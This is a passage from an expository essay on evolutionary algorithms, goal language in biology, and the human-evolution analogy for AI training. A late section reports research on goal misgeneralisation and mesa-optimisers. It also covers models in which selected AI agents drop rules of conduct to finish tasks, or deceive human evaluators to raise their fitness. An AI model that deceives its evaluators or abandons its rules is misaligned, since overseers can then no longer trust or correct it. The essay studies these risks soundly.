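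Machines in real runs reached about that size. According to the slides, the final machines in the first four experiments had between eight and ten states, and one experiment produced perfect predictors after the 19th symbol. The mutations added or deleted a state, redirected a link between states, or changed the starting state. *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, a mid-1990s paper by Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, also included changes to an output symbol, as in the example above.

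Without a penalty for size, a machine could grow until it stored the whole sequence. When Fogel and his colleagues subtracted 0.01 from the score for each state, the machines stayed much smaller and, after the early symbols, predicted about as well as machines without the penalty. In another run, the researchers reversed every symbol of the environment after the 120th, and the machines grew rapidly as they adapted to the new sequence.

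In the most striking experiment, the environment was a sequence with a 1 at each prime position and a 0 elsewhere, beginning 01101010001. The machines came to predict it quite well with very few states. This was less impressive than it sounds because primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so a machine that always predicts 0 is correct for 75 of the first 100 positions and 832 of the first 1,000.

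The researchers then changed the fitness function to reward rare events. A correctly predicted 1 earned as many points as there had been 0s before it, and a correctly predicted 0 as many as there had been 1s. The machines quickly came to treat numbers divisible by 2 and 3 as not prime, and showed some sign of doing the same for multiples of 5. A machine can rule out multiples of 2 and 3 by counting to six repeatedly, since every prime above 3 is one more or one less than a multiple of six. No finite-state machine can predict the primes perfectly for ever, because its predictions would eventually repeat and the primes don't. The machines found a real regularity only after the researchers changed the scoring, and they had no general test for primes.

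### Where the intelligence was supposed to be

The researchers also had people predict the next symbol from the previous ten, and the evolutionary process consistently did better. One objection is that this compares a person with a succession of machines, each adapted to the growing record. *Evolutionary Programming*, a fuller version of the lecture slides, accepts this description and attributes the intelligence to the evolving system rather than to any one machine in it.

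This is a claim about the process, and under the 1966 definition it is defensible. The loop predicts its environment through its best current machine, and it replaces that machine when another predicts better. But Fogel, Owens and Walsh supplied the objective, and the "suitable response" in these experiments was usually no more than printing the predicted symbol. Much therefore depends on whether intelligence requires a system to have its own objective. (Fogel's son David later proposed a broader definition meant to include evolving species.)

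According to the slides, the book's larger argument was that science is an evolutionary process in which people generate models and test them, so simulating evolution mechanises the scientific method. The book also suggested that machines evolved for self-preservation might begin to show self-awareness. The comparison with science fits the testing of models better than their invention. A scientist whose model fails can ask why it failed and design the next one accordingly, the advantage Turing gave his experimenter over random mutation.

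A pattern-recognition experiment also disappointed the researchers. They made sixteen signals in four groups of similar shape and evolved a predictor for each signal. They expected a machine evolved on one signal to predict the others in its group well. Each machine predicted its own signal, but the scores did not reproduce the groups. Fogel replied that a machine needn't judge similarity as people do, and that the requirement that it do so had held AI back. That is a reasonable view of intelligence in general, but the experiment still failed at the task its designers had set.

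### Why AI researchers were hostile

Many AI researchers received the book badly, partly because its title promised artificial intelligence but its main experiments predicted a cycle of twelve binary symbols. Friedberg's failure was also recent, and people who were writing programs that reasoned with symbols saw random mutation as a way of avoiding the problem. Years before the book, Minsky had doubted that any one simple mechanism, such as hill-climbing, would lead to an efficient general problem solver. He expected an intelligent machine to need a variety of mechanisms arranged in hierarchies.

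The mesa objection applies less strongly to finite-state machines than to Friedberg's programs. Fogel scored machines by their fraction of correct predictions, so a machine could do slightly better than its parent, as the one with seven correct predictions did. But some changes, like the redirected link, had no effect, and there would be more of these in larger problems.

Fogel's later runs show that the search could work, but that it could be unreliable even on the original cycle and depended heavily on settings that people chose. Fogel and Fogel (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, a report for the US Army, noted that thirty earlier runs had produced no perfect predictor. When they set the chance of adding a state to 30 per cent and of deleting one to 10 per cent, five runs out of ten produced one. They also tried flipping each symbol with a probability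 of one in six, so that even a perfect model of the cycle could be right only about 83 per cent of the time. The machines fitted the noise as well as the signal, and the best of ten runs got about 65 per cent of its predictions right. The worst was no better than a coin toss after 196 predictions.

### An engineering method in Berlin

In 1964, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students at the Technical University of Berlin, wanted to find shapes with low drag but had no formula for them. They did not claim to be creating intelligence. In one early experiment, they put a plate in a wind tunnel. Its five hinges could each take 51 positions, which allowed about 345 million shapes. They made small random changes to the hinges, measured the drag, and kept each new shape that reduced it. The plate started as a zigzag and became nearly flat. A flat plate was already known to be best, which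 made this a good test. Schwefel later used the method on a nozzle and found an odd, bulging shape that worked much better than the conventional one.

They called the method an evolution strategy. In its original form it has one parent and one offspring. If the parent is a list of numbers $x$, the offspring is

$$x' = x + \sigma z$$

where $z$ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and $\sigma$ is the noise scale. The offspring replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Otherwise the parent stays and has another offspring.

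Choosing $\sigma$ is the hard part, because very small changes succeed almost half the time but gain little, while large ones nearly always overshoot. Rechenberg worked out the best compromise for two idealised landscapes. On one, the score depends only on the distance $R$ from the best point. When the number of variables, $n$, is large, progress is fastest with $\sigma$ at about $1.22R/n$. About 27 per cent of offspring then succeed, and each trial brings the parent closer by about $0.2R/n$ on average. With $\sigma$ at a tenth of that value, 48 per cent succeed, and at three times that value only 3 per cent do. In both cases progress is less than a quarter as fast.

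On the other landscape, a narrow corridor, the best success rate was about 18 per cent. Rechenberg settled on a one-fifth rule for both. The rule increases the noise scale if more than a fifth of recent offspring beat their parents, and reduces it if fewer do. It is useful because an engineer can count successes without knowing $R$ or the shape of the landscape. It can fail, for example, on a ridge so sharp that few steps succeed at any reasonable size, where it keeps shrinking the steps until the search almost stops.

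The formula also implies that the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of variables. Even with the best noise scale, halving the distance takes about 340 trials for 100 variables and 3,400 for 1,000. The growth is only proportional, but this is about the easiest kind of landscape to search.

The only thing this strategy learns from a failed offspring is that it failed. Minsky had already sketched a way to use every trial in his survey. The machine would jitter all the parameters at once, correlate each one's jitter with the change in the score, and slowly shift each parameter in the direction associated with improvement. Modern evolution strategies do much the same when they move the parent by a score-weighted average of the noise.

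### Holland's genetic algorithm

John Holland of the University of Michigan set out a general theory of adaptation in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), whose subtitle listed biology, control and artificial intelligence as applications. His aim was broader than that of the Berlin engineers, who had confined themselves to search, but he did not present his populations as intelligent in the way Fogel did.

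Fogel and colleagues distinguish methods that imitate genes from methods that imitate behaviour. Fogel, Rechenberg and Schwefel mainly wanted offspring that behaved much like their parents. Holland, following earlier simulations by Alex Fraser and Hans Bremermann, copied the way chromosomes mix. His genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, usually of 0s and 1s, and gives each string a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to its score. It then cuts each pair of parents at a random point and swaps their ends, which is called crossover. It also occasionally flips a bit, which is called mutation. If the parents are 110010 and 001111 and the cut comes after the third bit, crossover produces 110111 and 001010. Crossover can combine good parts that arose in different strings, whereas mutation alone would have to find them all within one line of descent.

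Holland analysed this with schemas, patterns in which some positions are fixed and the rest can be anything. The schema 11********, for example, contains every ten-bit string that starts with two 1s. Let $m$ be the number of strings in the population that match a schema, $f$ their average score, and $\bar{f}$ the average score of the population. Let $L$ be the length of the strings, $d$ the distance between the schema's first and last fixed positions, and $k$ the number of fixed positions. If crossover happens with probability $p_c$ and each bit flips with a small probability $p_m$, the expected number of matching strings in the next generation satisfies

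$$E[m'] \geq m\,\frac{f}{\bar{f}}\left(1 - p_c\frac{d}{L-1} - p_m k\right)$$

The fraction $f/\bar{f}$ is the selection recursion applied to a pattern instead of a type. The bracket allows for the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the pattern up. Suppose the strings in a schema score 20 per cent above average, $p_c$ is 0.7, and $p_m$ is 0.001. The guaranteed growth factor is about 1.10 for 11********, but only about 0.36 for 1********1, because any cut would separate its two fixed bits. Short patterns with above-average scores therefore spread. Holland argued that a genetic algorithm tests a great many patterns at once, since every ten-bit string matches 1,024 schemas.

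This schema theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain why genetic algorithms work, although people long cited it as the reason. It covers only one generation, and $f$ is the average over the matching strings currently in the population, so a schema that is above average now may soon be below average. The theorem also holds for every fitness function, including those on which the algorithm performs terribly. In 1995 the theorist Lee Altenberg derived it from Price's equation and argued that it has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. Performance depends on whether fit parents tend to produce fit offspring under crossover and mutation, which the theorem doesn't specify.

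In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland tested the idea on a problem designed to suit crossover. A string of 64 bits earned points for each of eight blocks that contained only 1s, so a genetic algorithm could in principle find the blocks separately and combine them. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average. A simple hill climber, which flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless it was worse, needed about 6,200. The genetic algorithm was slowed because when one string completed a block, its copies took over the population and carried along any 0s they had elsewhere, which displaced partly finished blocks in other strings. The same kind of linkage helps damaging genes spread in sexual populations.

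## Speaking of evolution's goals, 1966 to the present

A program that breeds wing shapes can fairly be said to be looking for a low-drag wing, because a programmer wrote that standard into it. Biologists talk the same way about organisms, genes and evolution itself, although nobody wrote a standard for them. Darwin and Wallace had argued over whether the word "selection" implied a chooser. In the 1960s, the argument shifted to what the supposed goals were and whose they were.

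### Function and lucky accident

In the mid-1960s, many biologists explained traits as being good for the species. The ornithologist Dean Amadon, for example, had written that males of species where one male mates with several females can live dangerously because "males need not be as numerous as females". Williams (1966), in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the last chapter of his book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, argued that a species is not an adapted unit and that no mechanism has the function of keeping it going. He pointed out that the need Amadon described can only belong to the species, as if it had some collective interest. He suspected that biologists were unconsciously thinking of species as nations, and that some of them also hoped to find a moral order in nature.

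Williams thought it useful to say that the uterus is designed to protect the embryo, but he wanted a rule for when such statements about purpose are legitimate. Under his rule, an effect counts as a function only if a mechanism evolved to produce it; a benefit alone is not enough. Laying eggs is therefore the purpose of a turtle's trip up the beach, but drowning is not the purpose of a lemming's plunge into the water. In another of his examples, a fox that walks repeatedly through deep snow flattens a path, which makes its next trip easier. As Dawkins explains, paws inevitably flatten snow, so the benefit is a by-product.

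Williams also wanted biologists to attribute an adaptation to no higher level than the evidence requires. Bees in a hive divide up the work in ways that make sense only for the colony as a whole, whereas the average size and age distribution of a swarm of moths around a lamp are only statistics. He admitted that investigators mostly recognise design by intuition. Intuition is reliable enough for the eye, but people watched fish for centuries without working out the function of the lateral line, a sense organ along the fish's side.

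### Selfish genes and a blind watchmaker

The British biologist Richard Dawkins made goal language famous with *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He called genes selfish because a version of a gene that gets itself copied more often becomes more common, whether or not it helps its carrier or the species. He allowed himself to write as if genes had conscious aims, as long as he could translate the sentences back into respectable terms. He later set the same condition for claims about adaptation. Anyone who makes one, he writes, must be able to defend a strictly Darwinian account of how the trait evolved, in which the trait benefits whatever selection acts on.

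The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-Juggling* (1979) that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects and set motives aside. That answers her complaint about genes, but she also worried, with some reason, about what readers would conclude about people. A parent's devotion to a child can be sincere even if it exists because genes for devotion got copied. In his first chapter, Dawkins urged readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish", moving from genes to human character without argument. In the thirtieth anniversary edition he asked readers to delete that sentence.

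In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins responded to the theologian William Paley, who had argued that living things, like watches, must have a maker who planned them. Dawkins argued that selection produces the appearance of planning without foresight. As Sterelny and Griffiths explain in *Sex and Death* (1999), this means that selection can't favour a currently harmful trait for the sake of a later benefit. Feathers turned out to be useful for flight, but selection could not have kept them for that reason before anything flew. They must have been useful for something else, or at least not harmful enough to disappear.

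Dawkins illustrated the power of gradual selection with a program that bred a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 possible characters in each place, a random typist has about one chance in $10^{40}$ of producing the line in one attempt. His program copied a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the line, and repeated the process. On its first run, it reached the line in 43 generations. The program demonstrates well how small improvements accumulate, but it is a poor model of where they lead, because it compared every string with a distant target that Dawkins had chosen and, as he warned, life has no such target.

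### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a child's toy that sorts balls, a closed tube divided by discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of each size have their own colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. Sober said that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, since colour has no effect on whether a ball fits through a hole. Similarly, hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive.

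Price's equation can't make this distinction by itself. Suppose the toy contains ten small green balls and ten large red ones, and each ball scores 1 if it reaches the bottom and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance between score and smallness is 0.25, as is the covariance between score and greenness. If we repaint the balls so that half of each size is green, the covariance with smallness stays the same, but the covariance with greenness falls to zero. Sober's distinction is therefore about causes, and we can test it by separating two traits that normally occur together.

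The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended goal language more broadly. He said we take the "intentional stance" when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as chess players do when they assume that a chess computer wants to win. He also thought that selection produces "free-floating rationales", or reasons for a trait that nobody ever had in mind. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo has a good reason to push its host's eggs out of the nest, because it will then get all the food, but neither the chick nor anything else knew that reason when the behaviour evolved.

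Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that Dennett saw no sharp line between real and "as if" intentions and asked only whether the stance is useful. Okasha has some sympathy with this view, but he gives a case in which the stance misleads. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. They appear to survey the ground and plan a route, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about which way to turn, based on the horizontal lines in their field of vision. The free-floating rationale explains why spiders with this rule caught more prey, but it misdescribes how an individual spider finds its way.

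### Traits that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that biologists cannot justify Sober's distinction. If two traits always occur together, animals with one leave exactly as many offspring as animals with the other. Fodor had earlier asked, for example, whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings.

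A breeder's intention could settle which of the two traits was selected for, but nature has no intentions. A scientific law could also settle it by connecting only one of the traits with reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that no such laws exist, because a trait's usefulness depends on everything around it. A white coat, for example, is useful on ice but a handicap in a forest. They concluded that there is no fact about which trait selection was for, and that natural selection therefore can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

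They are right that counting offspring can't separate the two traits, as the covariances for the toy confirm. But Sober, and the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, replied that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and a trait can be a cause without any mind picking it out. The toy has no mind, and no law of nature makes small things always win, yet the holes block large balls and paint makes no difference. With the bears, we could in principle put a white bear on dark ground and see whether seals noticed it sooner. If they did, the bears in the Arctic benefited from matching their background rather than from being white. It is harder to discover which trait helped when the two coincide, but there is still a fact about which one did.

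Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini could answer that a claim about what would happen on dark ground also needs a law to make it true. By that standard, an investigator could not say that a house burned down because of a spark rather than the colour of the curtains. No experiment could separate some pairs of descriptions, such as being white and reflecting nearly all visible light. Selection was not for one of these rather than the other, but biologists have no use for that distinction. The argument is stronger when the evidence is gone. Nobody can repaint an extinct animal, so we may never learn which of two linked traits helped its ancestors. This is a reason to be cautious about particular stories of adaptation, but it doesn't undermine natural selection.

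### When an organism can be treated as an agent

Selection for a trait may be an ordinary causal fact, but that alone doesn't justify words like "want" and "try". In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguished between treating an organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one. Wilson's review of the book illustrates the first with a cactus, whose goal is to survive and whose spines are part of its strategy. Okasha thinks that talk of organisms as agents is often justified, but that talk of selection as an agent often leads to confusion. An agent that chose the best available option would not lead a population to the lowest possible mean fitness, as selection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

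An essay on the site Prosocial World calls it a category mistake to describe evolution as conscious. It argues that natural selection appears to have a purpose but has none, and that genetic algorithms and animal breeding have purposes only because people do.

Okasha treats an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, the organism's fitness. He requires this because only the whole organism can want something, even though a single trait can have a function. He gives examples in which the unity partly breaks down, so that asking what the organism is trying to achieve would not yield a useful answer. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying the Y chromosome. The variant spreads because all the surviving sperm carry it, although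 the fly ends up with far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The climb benefits the parasite, which needs to get into the sheep.

Wilson objects that if this condition is strict, hardly any organism meets it, because most species have some conflict among their genes. If it is loose, it is less clear when we should switch from speaking of the organism's goals to speaking of its genes' goals. In the red fire ant, workers with a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it. This looks like a gene pursuing its own goal, but Wilson sees no reason not to attribute the goal to the ants. The condition is probably best used as a warning that talk of an organism's goals is reliable only to the extent that its genes benefit from the same outcomes,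 which a biologist can investigate.

Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious, and has accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia" for thinking in terms of agents. According to *Agential thinking*, a paper on the dangers of this style of thought, Dennett called the phrase a brilliant stroke of propaganda and complained that Godfrey-Smith had given neither good examples nor an extended argument. The biologist Gardner (2019) argues that biologists who are free to think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns, because logical problems that most people fail to solve become easy when they are about agents with goals. But the ease of thinking about agents isn't evidence that a particular hypothesis is true.

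### A test for sentences about goals

Dawkins's condition suggests a test for any sentence that attributes a goal to evolution or its products. The test is whether we can restate the sentence, without losing any of its meaning, as a claim about differences in reproduction and their causes.

One of Okasha's examples passes. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because, the sentence goes, they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Workers don't mate, and their unfertilised eggs develop into males, so the choice is between the queen's sons and other workers' sons. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25. Her relatedness to the son of a full sister is 0.375, and to the son of a half-sister, who has a different father, it is 0.125. Honeybee queens mate with many males. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, about a tenth of a worker's sisters are full sisters,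 and her average relatedness to their sons is

$$0.1 \times 0.375 + 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0.15$$

The queen's sons are therefore more likely to carry copies of the worker's genes. If eating other workers' eggs leaves room for more of the queen's sons and does the colony little harm, a gene variant that makes workers do it will spread. This restatement leaves out the bee's desires, but Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to have any here. We can also predict from it that if the queen had mated with only one male, workers should spare each other's eggs, judging by relatedness alone, because the average would be 0.375.

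"Evolution wants the species to survive" is false if it means that traits become common because they help the species to survive. The word "wants" hides this by suggesting that something is looking after the species. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors take over even as everyone's number of offspring falls, and selection among individuals would favour such a trait even if it drove the species extinct. The fruit fly's X-chromosome variant is a real case of the same problem, since males that carry it father only daughters, and a species needs some males.

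A defender could reply that species that die out leave no descendant species, so the ones we see today must be good at surviving. That is a legitimate claim about which kinds of species split more often or last longer, but it has to be tested by comparing species. The claim gives us no reason to expect an individual animal to have a trait that makes it sacrifice its own offspring for the species.

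The test shows what a sentence means, not whether it is true. "Polar bears are white so that seals don't see them" can be restated as a clear claim about past bears, seals and cubs, but that claim might be wrong. The test also applies to simulated evolution. When someone says that a simulated creature "cheats", they usually mean that its behaviour scored well under a fitness function that didn't measure what the programmer had in mind.

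### Organisms do not in general pursue fitness

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that an organism does not necessarily pursue fitness, even if all its traits evolved because they increased its fitness. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they described individuals as adaptation-executers and not fitness-maximisers. People have mechanisms that respond to particular cues because those responses were associated with having more offspring in past environments. When the environment changes, the mechanisms still respond to the same cues.

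Williams had already given the example of sweetness. An instinct to choose the sweetest fruit used to lead people to ripe, nutritious food, but it now leads many of us to eat more candy than fruit. Someone who pursued fitness would lose interest in sugar on learning that it had become harmful. Other animals also follow instincts when doing so doesn't serve their fitness. A female stickleback normally does well to accept the most active and red-bellied suitor, but she will prefer a grossly exaggerated model of a male to a normally coloured one.

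Contraception lets people satisfy a desire for sex, and often a desire to look after the children they already have, while leaving fewer descendants than they could. People limited their families long before modern contraception, by abstinence, late weaning and infanticide. The desires involved have probably not changed much, but it is now easier to see that they never included a desire for as many descendants as possible.

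Animals lack such a desire partly because it would be hard to act on. An animal finds out within hours whether it is still hungry, but it can't observe its expected number of offspring, and most of the evidence comes too late to use. A simple appetite that usually leads to good results works better than a correct goal that the animal can't pursue.

Another reason applies even to an organism that could do the calculation. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe a population of copies that all face the same choice. In 80 per cent of generations only those that choose A reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent only those that choose B do. An individual that always chooses A has the highest expected number of offspring. But if every copy does this, the population dies out the first time B is the right choice.

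Suppose instead that a share $q$ of the copies choose A, and that each successful copy leaves $m$ offspring. Over many generations, the population then grows by an average factor of

$$m\,q^{0.8}(1-q)^{0.2}$$

per generation. This is largest when $q$ is 0.8, where it is about $0.61m$, compared with $0.5m$ for an even split. A copy that follows this mixture succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, yet selection favours the mixture in the long run. The result depends on all the copies facing the same outcome. If each had its own independent luck, always choosing A would win.

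### The inference from human evolution to trained AI

Some AI researchers see a warning in this gap between what selection favoured and what people want. Hubinger and colleagues call a training procedure a base optimiser. If the resulting network itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that meet some goal, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". (The term is unrelated to Minsky's "mesa phenomenon".) Programmers write the training criterion, but the network's goal is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training.

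For example, suppose programmers train a system to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. A system with the goal of reaching doors and a system with the goal of reaching red things would score equally well. If the doors were then blue and the maze contained other red objects, the second system would skilfully find its way to one of those objects instead of the door. This is the same problem as with the polar bear, but here researchers can change the colour of the doors to test which goal the system has.

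In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. This supports the warning that a trained system may learn something that merely coincided with the intended goal. It doesn't show that the network searches through plans, which a mesa-optimiser must also do by definition.

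Human evolution is used as a larger example of the same thing. It selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who care about other things. The argument is that training an AI system for one goal may likewise produce a system that pursues another. Some researchers also expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly jump and its training in good behaviour stops working. They compare this to how human civilisation developed much faster than biological evolution.

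Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison gives evolution the wrong role. Genes shape an adult's values only indirectly, by building a brain with a way of learning and some built-in rewards. The person then acquires values over a lifetime. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. In most species nearly all of this learning disappears at death. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In Pope's view, this explains the sudden rise of civilisation.

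AI training resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution, because backpropagation adjusts the network's own weights at every step. Evolution makes a small change to the learning rule only after a lifetime of billions of learning steps, and the results of that learning are lost.

Pope also rejects the usual account of contraception, in which evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. A modern person is a new system that learned in modern surroundings from the start. Contraception therefore doesn't show a trained system changing its behaviour when its inputs change, as the network that ran past the coin did. In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope recommended studying how people form values during their lives instead, because we can observe that process today and experiment on it, whereas we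 can't measure what selection acted on in the distant past.

The strength of this objection depends partly on how large a role learning plays in human psychology, which is unsettled. CuriousApe11, a user of the forum LessWrong, raised much the same objection in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but noted that others, including Tooby and Cosmides and the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning a smaller role. If they are right, evolution shaped human motives more directly and Pope's distinction matters less. Another participant, Charlie Steiner, suggested that evolution could become a better comparison if future AI systems do a lot of learning how to learn.

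Byrnes also argued that the basic lesson doesn't depend on evolution. Training a system with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will aim to maximise that reward, or even know what the reward is. The coin experiment is better evidence for this than contraception, because it involves a trained network and the researchers changed only the coin's position.

Other replies to Pope are less convincing as a defence of the analogy. Pope had concluded that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that by this standard we would have to discard most historical comparisons whose causes we understand. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it does not address Pope's narrower claim that the mechanism behind the rise of civilisation is missing from AI training.

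*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* attacks the analogy from the opposite side, arguing that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. It argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we should expect to find traces of earlier ones that died out this way. But we know of only one species that built a civilisation, and its birth rates have lately fallen below replacement level in many countries. Selection also favours some variants over others whether the population grows or shrinks.

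*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, presents both positions. One character expects AI training to repeat the history of human evolution, with the first powerful systems having goals that bear no resemblance to what their makers trained them for. The other, Simplicia, answers that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Both can be right about the maze, since the system reaches the door every time until someone changes the colour. Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want another, but it doesn't show how often AI training will do the same.

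Some recent work models selection among AI systems themselves, without comparing them to humans. Developers copy systems that do well and discard others, which can meet Lewontin's conditions. Brennan and colleagues applied their model to AI agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the environment rewards only finished tasks, selection favours agents that always finish them, and these agents die out the first time an environment rewards conduct instead. Agents that learn from experience come to choose each option as often as their environment rewards it, but later training on tasks alone can undo this. The researchers found similar patterns in small neural networks, though they don't claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

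In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI system gives up some of its own replication when it serves humans. Selection can still favour serving humans, but only if humans direct their rewards, or their help after a disaster, towards the systems that serve them. If every system gets the same help, the ones that serve humans get nothing extra in return for the replication they give up, so they become rarer.

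*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces random mutation with AI systems designing their own successors, while humans control a fitness function that allocates resources. Under certain conditions, fitness in the model concentrates on the highest reachable value. Biologists could not prove this kind of result for organisms in general. However, high fitness need not mean usefulness to humans. If deceiving human evaluators raises a system's fitness above what its real abilities would give it, selection in the model favours both ability and deception.

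## Evolving the weights of small networks, 1988–2009

A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought backpropagation to a wide audience. Within two years, a few researchers were trying to set neural network weights with genetic algorithms instead.

They did so partly because for some tasks nobody knows the right output. One such task, a standard test in control engineering, is balancing a pole hinged to a cart. Fifty times a second, a network reads the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and pushes the cart left or right. In *Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems*, Whitley, Dominic and colleagues (1993) write one attempt as 100011110000F, where 1 is a push to the right, 0 a push to the left, and F the fall. Ordinary backpropagation needs a target output for each of the twelve pushes, but the only feedback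 is that the pole fell after the last one. A genetic algorithm can work with just the number of pushes before the fall.

Recurrent networks, in which connections loop back so that earlier inputs affect later outputs, were another reason to evolve weights. Backpropagation can train them, but at the time this took a lot of computation, and it could not train units with abrupt thresholds. A genetic algorithm works the same way on all these networks. In a 1995 review of the field, *Evolutionary Algorithms for Neural Network Design and Training*, Branke added that a population searches several regions at once, so it should be less likely to get stuck at the equivalent of one of Wright's minor peaks.

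### One generation on nine weights

A common first test was exclusive-or, the task of the nine-weight network described earlier, in which the network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training* (Kitano, 1990) used a network of the same shape and encoded each candidate as a list of its weights, from $w_1$ to $w_9$. The population had 50 lists, with random starting weights between −5 and 5.

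To score a list, the program runs the network on all four possible inputs. Kitano's units were smooth, so he could add up the squared errors, and he set fitness to one divided by the square of that total. A network with half the error of another was therefore four times as likely to reproduce. With abrupt units, we can simply count correct outputs. The wanted outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and two made-up candidates do as follows:

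| | $w_1$ to $w_3$ | $w_4$ to $w_6$ | $w_7$ to $w_9$ | Outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.1, 1.7, −0.9 | 1.4, 1.2, −2.0 | 1.8, 0.6, −0.7 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Q | 1.9, −0.4, −1.1 | 0.8, 2.3, −2.6 | 1.5, −2.2, −0.6 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |

Selection picks both as parents because they score better than most random lists. Recombination then cuts both lists at the same place, say after the sixth weight, and swaps the ends. The child with P's first six weights and Q's last three outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, all correct. It inherits P's two hidden units, one of which comes on when at least one input is 1 and the other when both are. P's output unit adds the two, but the child has Q's output weights, which subtract the second from the first, as the task requires. The other child combines the less useful parts and gets only two outputs right.

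Mutation could also have solved the problem, because lowering P's eighth weight by 2 makes P perfect. Lowering it by only 1, however, changes none of P's outputs. This is an example of Minsky's flat ground, and it is why Branke recommends a score that varies continuously instead of a count of correct answers. After recombination and mutation, the new lists replace the old ones and the program scores them. Kitano also copied the two best lists unchanged into each generation, so that the best score could never fall.

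### Sonar lines, sums and poles

Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, trained a network for a real problem. Underwater microphones produce images in which a sound of steady pitch appears as a line, and the network used four measurements to classify whether a line was of an interesting type. It had hidden layers of seven and ten units, and 126 weights. The training set had 236 examples, and the population was again 50.

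They tried several kinds of mutation and recombination, averaging ten runs of each. The best mutation picked two units and added random numbers to all the weights leading into them, on the theory that those weights work as a group. The kind of recombination made little difference. They then compared 10,000 evaluations by the genetic algorithm with 5,000 passes of backpropagation through the data, which they judged fair because a backpropagation pass takes more than twice as much computing as an evaluation. The genetic algorithm ended with the lower error.

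Montana and Davis mention that Darrell Whitley had tried to train networks this way in 1988 and failed. His early programs encoded each weight as eight bits. They solved exclusive-or easily, but training a 35-weight network to add two two-bit numbers took a population of 5,000 and up to a million recombinations, and was far slower than backpropagation. He made progress after switching to real numbers, cutting the population to about 50, and relying more on mutation and less on recombination, the part of the genetic algorithm that Holland had valued most. In the 1993 version, a mutation added a random number between −10 and 10 to every weight, although the starting weights only ranged from −2.5 to 2.5. Whitley and colleagues called the result a "genetic hill-climber", and it trained a signal-detection network of about 500 weights in roughly the time backpropagation took.

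On pole balancing, their 35-weight network, trained by a genetic algorithm, learned about as well as one trained by the adaptive heuristic critic, a leading method at the time. That method trains a second network to predict failure and uses its predictions to create target outputs for training the first by backpropagation. The genetic algorithm did not need a second network.

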